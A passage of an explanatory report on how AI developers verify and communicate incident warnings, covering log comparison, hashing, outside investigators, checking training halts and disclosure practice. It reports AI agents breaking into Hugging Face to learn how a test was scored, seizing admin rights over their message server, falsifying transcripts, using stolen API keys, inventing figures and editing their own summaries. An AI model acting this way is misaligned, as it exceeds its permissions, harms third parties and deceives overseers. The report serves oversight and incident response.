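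A second independent match with the same error rates would raise Northgate's confidence from 95% to above 99%. But an account name and a network address from the same log line amount to little more than one piece of evidence.

A match can establish that an event happened and roughly when, but not who was in control, since an intruder could have been using Larkfield's machines. An empty search is also hard to interpret, because the company may have deleted its older logs or the intruder may have changed addresses.

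Some warnings are about things that leave no trace to search for, such as a dangerous capability. If Larkfield reports one, Northgate can instead run Larkfield's test on its own model. This may take longer, but it shows whether Northgate's model has the capability, which is what Northgate most wants to know.

### Within days: comparing logs

Each company's logs cover one end of the connection. Larkfield reported 14 logins to Northgate's server. If Northgate's records show 17, another agent or someone else with the password made the extra three. Before comparing logs, the companies have to correct for differences between their clocks, because a two-minute error can make it look as though someone used a password before stealing it.

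Agents' transcripts, the records of what they did and wrote, may be harder to line up by time. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined transcripts from the July incident. These gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. The investigators developed a method for estimating them and checked it against 20 actions for which OpenAI had retrieved the exact time.

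Northgate can also test whether Larkfield's log is complete. It picks 100 connections at random from its own records and asks Larkfield to find the matching entries. If Larkfield finds all 100, Northgate can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of such entries are missing. Northgate has to choose the connections, because otherwise Larkfield could offer 100 entries it knows are there. The test covers only traffic between the two companies, so it wouldn't reveal that the same agent had also broken into a third company.

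Comparing logs can settle the order of events and how far an intruder got. It helps much less in finding out why an agent acted, or anything that neither company recorded. Such gaps in the records may be common. According to the research group METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research later spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

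### Fixing a log's contents with a hash

Lawyers may need days to approve handing over a log, and Northgate may worry that Larkfield is altering it while the lawyers decide. Larkfield can address this by sending a hash of the log, a short fingerprint calculated from the file. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string.

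1. At 03:10 on the night of the incident, Larkfield copies its log and adds a long random number to the end.
2. It calculates the hash of the copy and sends it to Northgate, which notes the time. Larkfield can also publish the hash, so that customers and regulators can later hold it to the same log.
3. When the lawyers agree, Larkfield hands over the copy, including the random number.
4. Northgate calculates the hash for itself. If it gets the same 64 characters, nobody has changed the log since 03:10.

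The random number prevents guessing. Nobody can work backwards from a hash to the file, but a rival that knows everything in the file except a four-digit number can hash all 10,000 possible versions in a moment and see which one matches.

Larkfield may want to reveal its log for the hour of the incident and keep the rest of the day's log private. It can hash each hour's log separately, put the 24 hashes in a list, and send Northgate a hash of the list. Later it hands over the list and the log for that one hour. Northgate checks that the log's hash matches its entry in the list, and that the list's hash matches the one it received that night.

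However, a hash can't show that the log was complete or true when Larkfield made it. Larkfield can hash a forged log, or one that leaves out a machine, as easily as an accurate one. It could also prepare two versions, send hashes of both, and later produce whichever suited it better. Northgate should therefore ask for one hash per log and a list of the systems each log covers.

The July incident shows how a company could commit in good faith to a false record. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the server that held their messages. OpenAI collected the messages on 20 July, so a hash calculated that day would have locked in a record that the agents had already had a chance to alter. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that the agents had made material changes, but could not rule it out. They also estimated that agents had deliberately falsified entries in more than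 7% of the transcripts, though all the cases they found were small experiments and easy to spot.

Developers could narrow this gap by hashing each new part of a log every few minutes and sending the hashes to a machine that the agents can't reach. An agent that took over a server at 02:00 could then falsify later entries but could not change earlier ones without detection. In October METR argued that companies should protect the tools they use to observe AI systems as carefully as their most critical security infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

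### Within weeks: outside investigators

Outside investigators can read evidence that one developer would never show another, but they are slow. According to The Decoder, METR has acknowledged that a full investigation of why AI agents misbehaved could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

The assessment of the July incident was narrow. OpenAI asked for it and reached an agreement with the investigators on 29 July, nine days after recognising its agents' role. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and published their findings on 26 August. They took no payment, but by their estimate used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

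Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI let the independent assessors look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the formal period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. Either way, the assessment left out the agents' behaviour in May and the attacks on OpenAI's own network after 13 July.

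The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data from OpenAI but could not search its systems themselves. They also could not run the model that had led the attack, and OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using it too.

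On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the limits of this set, and for the third visit OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts chosen with a broader search. If the investigation had ended after two days, as originally planned, they would have based their conclusions on about a fifth of the transcripts they eventually read. To check how complete the larger collection was, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the collection for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages, although many of the transcripts had small gaps.

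With this evidence they could answer questions that neither company could have settled from its own logs. They estimated that roughly 700 agents joined the attack, and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored. Journalists had generally assumed that the agents were looking for the answers.

Hugging Face would also have wanted to know, for example, how much the agents took and whether OpenAI had really stopped them. The agreement excluded the extent of the security compromise, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and the quality of its investigation and planned repairs. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. The assessment is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved during one week, but it does very little to show that OpenAI's account of its own response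 is correct.

The transcripts were too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators caught the agents making several errors and expected there were others. They noticed no lies but were not confident they would have detected one.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators kept the right to describe the terms they worked under, and wrote that, except where noted, the redactions hid nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting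 and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. A company that wants a rival to rely on an outside investigation should let the rival suggest some of the questions and should give up control over what the investigators publish.

### "We have stopped training"

A developer that has halted a training run and wants a rival to do the same needs the rival to believe that it has stopped. The rival will find this harder to check than a report of a break-in, because its own logs contain no trace of a training run in someone else's data centre.

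A claim has to be precise before the other side can check it. "We have stopped training" could refer to one run or to all of them, and the company might still be testing the model or letting its staff use it. A company may also be honestly mistaken about what it has stopped. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of models behind the July attack, but on 29 July the company found and shut down another checkpoint (a saved copy of a model at one stage of training) from the same family.

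Three kinds of check could help, and they work at different speeds.

| Check | Time to an answer | What it can show | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements by staff | Hours | People close to the run believe it has stopped | They may not know about every copy, or may be afraid to speak |
| Inspection of computing use | Days, if inspectors already have access | The listed chips are not training the model | The company may be using chips that aren't on the list |
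| Embedded evaluators | Days, if they are already inside the company | Internal records and staff accounts agree that the run has stopped | The company may limit what they see or publish |

Staff statements are the easiest evidence to obtain. A large training run needs many people to keep it going, and some of them would notice if it continued after an announced halt. For its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR interviewed key employees, and also used unredacted internal documents and written answers to its questions. It tried to mark the conclusions that depended on this non-public evidence so that readers could tell how much they were taking on trust.

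Five engineers who all say training has stopped may be repeating one announcement from their manager, in which case they count as one source. An interviewer would learn more by asking what each of them saw firsthand, such as when the job disappeared from their screens. The company shouldn't choose all the interviewees, and interviewees need to know that they won't be fired for answering truthfully. After reports that OpenAI executives had pressed staff to keep quiet about the wiki case, a rival might reasonably discount what OpenAI's employees said in front of their managers.

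Inspecting computing use relies less on anyone's word. Suppose Larkfield's run occupies 60,000 chips that each draw 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. Stopping it should cut the data centre's power use by 84 megawatts, a drop the electricity meter would clearly show. But Larkfield might use the idle chips to answer customers' questions, and then the reading would hardly change.

To tell the difference, inspectors need to see what the chips are doing, but they don't have to check every chip. If Larkfield had secretly kept 1% of its chips on the training run, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. They would still have to recognise training when they saw it. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, much of the computing consists of running the model to produce attempts, which can look much like serving customers.

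Larkfield can also send Northgate a hash of its latest checkpoint on the day it halts training. When training resumes, an inspector confirms that it starts from the same file. This would show that the official run made no progress during the halt, though Larkfield could have kept training a second copy elsewhere.

Most research on such inspections focuses on governments. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded that states could eventually check compliance with rules on large-scale AI work in six largely independent ways. Some rely on security features in the chips or on devices attached to them, and others on people, including whistleblower programmes. They also warned that much of the technology had yet to be built or stress-tested. For now, a developer that needs to prove a halt has to rely on meters, job records and people.

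The usual objections to inspection are secrecy, cost and evasion. Secrecy is a concern because records of computing use can reveal a model's size, how a company trains it and when it is likely to be ready, all of which would be useful to a competitor. A neutral inspector who reports only whether a training run has stopped would solve most of this problem, but inspectors can also be hacked. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

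Inspection also takes staff and equipment, which someone has to pay for during the long periods when nobody is claiming to have halted. The companies would have to arrange access in advance, because access that takes three months to negotiate is useless for a ten-day halt. Company lawyers may object that a system for monitoring each other's halts looks like evidence of an agreement to restrict output.

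Inspectors can only sample chips they know about, so a company can evade them by renting others. But hiding a run usually means shrinking it. If Larkfield moved its run to 3,000 hidden chips, a twentieth of the original number, it would make about half a day's normal progress in ten days. Inspections that missed runs of that size would therefore still remove most of the reason to lie.

### What became of the promise to embed evaluators

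Embedded evaluators are outside staff who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to bring them in, and Anthropic has so far done more. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR employees company computers, office space, and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

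Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios modelos de IA* (2026) describes more of the terms. Anthropic's employees may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can publish its assessments without permission. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. These terms are considerably better than those of the July assessment, in which OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public.

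Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison works against the company, because bank examiners work in whole teams and follow procedures established over decades. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. His objection is fair for a general audit, but checking whether one training run has stopped is a much smaller job, and six people who already know the company's systems could probably do it.

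OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering them checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers, depending on the evaluation. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

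The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues they fall well short of what Sam Altman promised. The engagements are short (four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce), and the evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, the check that matters most for a claimed halt. Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which seems to rely largely on an NPR report, adds that evaluators cannot have substantive conversations with employees OpenAI hasn't approved in advance unless the evaluators involve management. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others, and that the industry does not yet have established standards for this work.

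OpenAI has also limited how Apollo can use what OpenAI employees say. According to the terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a supposedly halted run was still going, Apollo would have to find the run in the records it can see, or ask OpenAI to confirm the remark, before publishing this. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. A rival would learn something from that report, but probably too late to use it in deciding whether to halt.

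Employees may also be reluctant to talk. Three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on the July assessment have since left OpenAI. According to thezvi, OpenAI dismissed them, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration, and all three now see the new terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, the researchers' former colleagues are likely to be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

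Embedded evaluators would be most useful to a rival if it could question them directly. Northgate might phone an evaluator inside Larkfield, ask whether a particular training run had stopped at a particular time, and get a yes or no the same day without learning anything else about Larkfield's work. The reported terms at Anthropic and OpenAI include no such procedure. Both arrangements center on published assessments, and METR's listed publications up to early November include two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report but nothing about whether a company had stopped training when it said it had.

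## Private message, public statement, or both

A developer with urgent news can call the people it concerns, announce it publicly, or do both. A call is quicker because nobody has to prepare a press statement. The caller can also discuss guesses, hostnames and stolen accounts that the developer would not publish, and an intruder who follows the news learns nothing from the call.

However, she has to know whom to call. A public statement also reaches people the sender doesn't know are involved. On 17 September 2026, for example, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations published an open letter about AI-enabled cyberattacks. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* reports their warning that defenders had a "limited window", perhaps only months, to strengthen their systems. The signatories could not have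 telephoned every water company and bank that needed the warning. The letter was also general enough to be of little use to attackers.

Publishing a statement also lets others correct it. If Hugging Face had described Modal's part in the July break-in only in a private message, the ambiguity it later corrected could have gone unnoticed for months, because nobody who knew better would have read it. A public promise is harder to abandon than a private one, which can make it more credible.

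### Audience costs

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models an international crisis as a "war of attrition", a contest that lasts until one side gives up or attacks. At each moment, each leader can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down suffers audience costs, the political damage at home described earlier, which grow as the public confrontation continues. A leader who is bluffing therefore does best to back down early, while the damage is still small. The longer a leader stays in, the more reason the other side has to believe that he would fight.

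In Fearon's model, the side whose public would punish it more for backing down is less likely to do so. Military strength and other observable advantages have no direct effect once the crisis has begun, presumably because both leaders took them into account before starting it. Fearon concluded that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states.

In *Audience costs and interstate crises*, Partell and Palmer tested the model's predictions on data about militarised disputes and generally found support for them. But clear examples are hard to find in the history of particular crises. Leaders tend to avoid threats that commit them unambiguously, and voters often care more about what a policy achieves than about whether the leader kept his word.

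Audience costs make a promise about the sender's own conduct more credible, but they add much less credibility to a claim of fact. If Larkfield announces that it will keep its model offline for a month, everyone can see whether it does. When it announces a flaw in a shared library, other engineers will want to test the library, and Larkfield's reputation matters only until they have tested it.

### The case for private threats

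In Fearon's model, speaking privately has no advantage, yet governments often do it. Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, explained this by giving the receiver a domestic audience too. A private threat is less credible because the sender can drop it without the public noticing. But the receiver can also give way unnoticed, which makes giving way easier. Kurizaki showed that a private threat of limited credibility can be as compelling as a fully credible public one. He illustrated this with the Alaska boundary dispute, in which the United States and Britain disagreed over Alaska's border with Canada.

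Suppose, as before, that Northgate loses 10 by halting a training run and 100 by ignoring a real danger. The figures below are also invented, and the example uses Kurizaki's idea rather than his model. Larkfield privately asks Northgate to halt, and Northgate thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is real. Northgate would lose 20 on average by ignoring the request but only 10 by halting, so it halts.

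If Larkfield asks publicly, it stakes its reputation on the claim, and Northgate raises its estimate to 40%. But customers and investors would now see a halt as an admission that Northgate's model is dangerous, and Northgate would lose another 35. It would lose 45 in total by halting and only 40 by ignoring the request, so it carries on, even though the public request is more credible than a private one.

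The public might instead blame companies that ignore safety warnings. If refusing publicly would cost Northgate 20 in lost business, carrying on would cost it 60, so it would halt after all. Before deciding whether to publish, Larkfield therefore needs to guess how Northgate's customers would react.

Private messages can also be more credible than the basic theory suggests. Trager argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that a private threat carries information because it can damage the whole relationship between two states, and a state that doesn't care much about the issue won't take that risk. Similarly, a developer that depends on a rival's help with security would hesitate to accuse that rival falsely, even in private.

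The best evidence on how governments respond to private and public signals comes from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2018) applied machine learning to more than 18,000 documents to see what changed the White House's view of Soviet resolve. Actions had the greatest influence, followed by private statements and then public ones. Katagiri and Min, *Public and Private Signals*, a draft of the same study, attributes the weaker influence of public statements to noise, since each one competes with many others to be noticed and believed. This was one crisis between two governments, but a security engineer at an AI company may have similar trouble judging the public statements of a rival's chief executive who posts every day.

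In *Going Private*, Baum (2004) gives a less flattering reason for secrecy. He argues that when the strategic stakes are modest, American presidents tend to avoid publicity unless they are confident of winning a fight, partly because public scrutiny makes a bad outcome more politically damaging. A company has the same reason to keep a moderately embarrassing incident quiet, so it should decide in advance which kinds of incidents it will make public.

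### Customers, investors and regulators

Companies have audiences too, but these don't always want what a rival would hope. *Autocratic Audience Costs*, an article about leaders who don't face free elections, sets out three conditions for audience costs. Some group must be able and willing to punish the leader, that group must dislike the leader backing down, and outsiders must be able to see that punishment is possible.

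Companies often meet the first condition. Customers can leave without coordinating with each other. A board can dismiss a chief executive, much as a small elite can remove an autocrat. Researchers whom rivals want to hire can threaten to leave.

The second condition is harder to meet. Voters may punish a president who makes a threat and then retreats, but few customers would punish a developer for putting a popular model back online early. Customers want the product, and investors want the revenue. A developer may therefore be punished less for breaking a public promise to halt than for breaking a promise such as notifying customers of a breach within a day. Employees who care about safety are more likely than customers to know about a broken halt and to object to it.

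As for the third condition, a rival can see cancelled contracts and falling share prices, but it usually sees anger among staff only when somebody resigns or talks to a journalist. A company could make its promise more believable by explicitly allowing employees to say so publicly if the company breaks it.

AI developers answer to regulators, and states have no real equivalent. The prospect of a fine discourages developers from making false announcements, but it also makes the legal delays described earlier more likely.

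Much of the theory also concerns conflicts where one side wants the other to give way. But when one company asks another to cancel a stolen password, a private call is enough, and neither company needs audience costs.

### How the two routes worked in July

On 16 July, Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it, so it could not have privately warned OpenAI as the likely culprit. It still used both public and private communication as far as it could. In its public notice, it advised all users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity, and promised to contact affected parties directly. By then it had closed the entry points and rebuilt the compromised machines, so the intruder could learn little of use from the notice.

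The notice prompted OpenAI's enquiry the next day and also spread through the press. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on 20 July, described the attack as apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. But the agents were identified only through a private comparison of evidence, not through publicity.

That comparison might have happened sooner if the notice had included something to search for. If Hugging Face already had the hostname of OpenAI's server, it could have published a hash of the hostname rather than the hostname itself, which would have pointed to a possible victim. Any company could then have hashed its own server names and looked for a match. Someone who guessed the hostname could also have checked it against the hash, so this works better for obscure internal names than for well-known ones.

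Public notices also fail to reach some people. One reader asked under Hugging Face's notice whether there was a feed for future security incidents. A developer that relies on announcements should at least let other developers subscribe to them.

OpenAI's statement of 21 July did more for companies outside the incident, because it prompted Anthropic to search its own records without OpenAI needing to know that Anthropic had a similar problem.

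### Public appeals to slow down

In 2026 people at leading developers also used public statements to tell competitors and the public that they might be willing to slow down. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

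Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay calling on companies to slow the improvement of their most advanced models. Sam Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and said this had been a main subject of discussion at OpenAI for weeks. According to Hindustan Times, he also promised to match Anthropic's commitment to independent evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay's direction was correct but the details needed work.

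These statements can be read as signals between companies that are each afraid to slow down alone. A company can tell one rival in a private call that it is willing to slow down if others do, but a public letter reaches all its rivals at once, and each knows that the others have seen it. This is close to the common knowledge that Rubinstein's players could never reach by exchanging messages. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, saw the July statement's main value as building shared awareness that companies need to coordinate, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

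The signatories' published comments also look sincere, because some express doubts that a public relations department would probably have left out. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI said he didn't know what form the tools should take.

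On the other reading, the companies were repairing their reputations and influencing future laws. The July statement asked Washington to act but did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause. Altman's reply came within days of reports that OpenAI had kept quiet about the wiki case. NDTV, relaying an Axios report, says that AI companies don't expect new regulation under current conditions but want to influence the laws that American leaders may consider after a catastrophe. The request for an antitrust waiver also gives officials grounds for suspicion.

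The two readings are compatible, because a company that sincerely wants to slow down but fears losing its position has good reason to lobby for rules that bind its competitors. The timing also does little to distinguish them, since a serious incident could frighten employees and damage the company's reputation in the same week.

The companies' next actions are better evidence. Both Anthropic and OpenAI brought in outside evaluators that autumn. Because Altman's promise was public and specific, critics could compare it with OpenAI's narrower terms. The resulting audience cost was small and consisted mostly of unfavourable commentary, but a private promise to Amodei would not have created one at all.

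The offers to slow down are much harder to test, because they depended on what others did. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued for continued rapid development, and President Trump dismissed the warnings of an existential threat. A speaker who expects somebody to refuse risks little by making a conditional offer, and nobody can accuse the speaker of breaking it until everyone else has accepted. Anthropic's training pause around the start of September came before the essay and followed its own model's unauthorised actions, so it is very weak evidence of whether Anthropic would stop because a rival did.

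A rival would learn more from an offer that named a training run, a length of time and the companies that would have to agree. Competition law makes such an offer risky, which may partly explain why the public statements were so vague.

### Private first, then public

Security researchers combine the two routes in a standard practice called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and sets a date for publication. The maker prepares a fix, and the finder and maker publish together when it is ready. If the date arrives first, the finder may publish anyway. Ninety days is a common limit, and finders usually shorten it when attackers are already using the flaw.

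The private period hides the flaw from attackers until a repair is available, and the deadline stops the maker from putting off the repair indefinitely. Publication should follow the repair quickly, because attackers can work out the flaw by comparing the program's old and new versions.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* covers flaws it finds in other people's software. If a security engineer finds the flaw, a second one reviews the report. A programme manager deals with the vendor. OpenAI prefers to report through the vendor's security email address, a private report on the code-hosting site GitHub, or a computer emergency response team (CERT), an organisation that coordinates such warnings. It avoids public bug trackers by default. OpenAI took roughly this route in July when it warned JFrog about Artifactory.

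A flaw that affects many companies is harder to keep secret. Suppose each company has a 2% chance of leaking the details during the private period. If five companies know, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. If thirty know, it is about 45%. The finder should therefore first tell whoever can repair the flaw and the few companies in most danger, then tell the others shortly before publication.

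The method needs changes when the finding is a dangerous capability. There may be no patch for a model that can help someone make a pathogen, so waiting 90 days won't make the details safe to publish. The finder can set a deadline for announcing that the capability exists and share the test that reveals it only with developers who need to run it. When an agent is active inside someone's systems, the private period should last hours.

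### Labels for passing a warning on

During the private period, each recipient needs to know whom it may tell. Security teams usually mark messages with the *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* from FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. The protocol defines four labels and a stricter version of one of them.

| Label | Who may receive the information | Possible use between developers |
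|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients, or the people at the meeting | The name of an employee under suspicion |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | A rival's unreleased model has a dangerous capability |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know | An attacker is using a named account on a hosting service |
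| TLP:GREEN | The wider community, but not through public channels | Network addresses that other security teams should search for |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | A published repair and instructions for installing it |

The TLP definitions are easy to misread in a hurry. A duty officer who receives a TLP:RED warning can't pass it to the engineer who would disable the account, so the label is a poor choice for most urgent requests. "Clients" means those who receive cybersecurity services from the organisation, which may exclude an ordinary customer. An "organisation" can be as broad as all the members of an information-sharing body, so a sender who wants to limit a message to one company should say so. If the sender doesn't define the "community" for TLP:GREEN, it means everyone in cybersecurity and defence.

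Senders can add their own restrictions, and recipients need the sender's explicit permission to share more widely. CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Definitions and Usage* repeats this rule. Different parts of a message can also have different labels. In the invented warning from Larkfield, the network address could be TLP:GREEN and the rest TLP:AMBER+STRICT. Larkfield would still need its extra sentence allowing Northgate to tell anyone who could stop the harm, because a person with a leaked password may not belong to any security community.

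The labels aren't contracts, and FIRST doesn't intend them to affect freedom-of-information laws. Companies still need the confidentiality terms in their standing agreement.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

Coordinated disclosure was designed for software flaws and doesn't cover when a company should publish an account of its own model's misbehaviour. OpenAI had no systematic rule for this when its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring of 2026. OpenAI said it stayed silent because the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. The company also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of software packages, only after others had made it public.

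The existing rules did not clearly prohibit that silence. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the EU code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category well.

On 16 September the company published OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee may flag a case. Safety and alignment staff then work out what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

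- OpenAI aims to publish cases that need little further investigation within six business days.
- It aims to publish cases that need a minor technical investigation within 12 business days.
- It sets no deadline for complex cases, including those in which it may have to notify a third party.

OpenAI released six reports at the same time. In one case, a model looking for earnings figures searched for exposed API keys (strings that work like passwords for software services) and used them without permission. When it still couldn't find the figures, it invented them. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* adds that another model altered the summaries it used to continue its work, and that OpenAI found 27 instances of such editing. The oldest case dated from October 2025, about eleven months before publication. OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and less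 frequent than ideal.

The framework should shorten such delays, since OpenAI now intends to publish even when it hasn't fully fixed the behaviour. Other developers may also adopt it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had also disclosed incidents months late, and that OpenAI wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

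Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told CBS News that the process "remains internal and voluntary", though he considered it a step in the right direction. Employees can ask for a case to go public, but OpenAI's technical staff decide whether it does. Before the framework appeared, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune that voluntary disclosure has its limits and that expanding the transparency laws would be a more lasting solution. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI publishes reports, but not which cases it leaves out.

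For a company whose systems OpenAI's agents have entered, the missing deadline matters more. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident would have gone onto the track for complex cases, which has no deadline. The incidents most likely to have outside victims therefore have no timetable. In July, once OpenAI recognised its agents' role, it moved faster than any of the new targets require.

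Companies have good reasons not to rush the full account of a complicated incident. Hal Lonas of the identity-verification company Trulioo told IT Brew that the time to disclosure should depend on the type of incident and on how long the company needs to fix its weaknesses. But a victim can cancel a password without the full account, so the owners of those API keys needed a private message long before September. OpenAI could leave its timeline for publication open-ended and add a separate deadline, in hours, for telling anyone whose systems or credentials its agents may have used.

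### Choosing a route

The table applies these considerations to four common cases. The times are untested starting points, and the developer's choice here does not change the deadlines for legally required reports.

| Case | Whom to tell first | When to publish | What would change the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known victim | The victim's duty officer, as soon as there is evidence worth checking, then any service the agent passed through | After the victim has closed the access and checked the draft for errors, and within two weeks | If the victim doesn't answer, try its hosting company or a national CERT. If there may be other victims, publish what they need to search for sooner. |
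| Unknown victims | Services that can identify the account owners, and other developers who can search their logs | Within a day, with indicators that people can search for | If an intruder is still active or leaked passwords still work, give the services a few hours to lock the accounts first. If an indicator points to a company that may be innocent, ask that company first or publish a hash. |
| Unpatched shared flaw | The software's maker, then the few developers in most danger | When a repair is ready, or after 90 days at most | If attackers are already using the flaw, or somebody leaks it, publish a workaround immediately. If the maker doesn't respond, go to a CERT. |
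| Request to halt | The person at the rival who can stop the run, with the evidence and a statement of what the sender has already halted. Each company then decides separately. | After the rival has had about two days to test the claim, without any details that would help someone misuse the capability | If many developers share the danger, or the rival ignores strong evidence, tell the government and publish sooner. If publicity would make halting harder for the rival, allow more time in private. |
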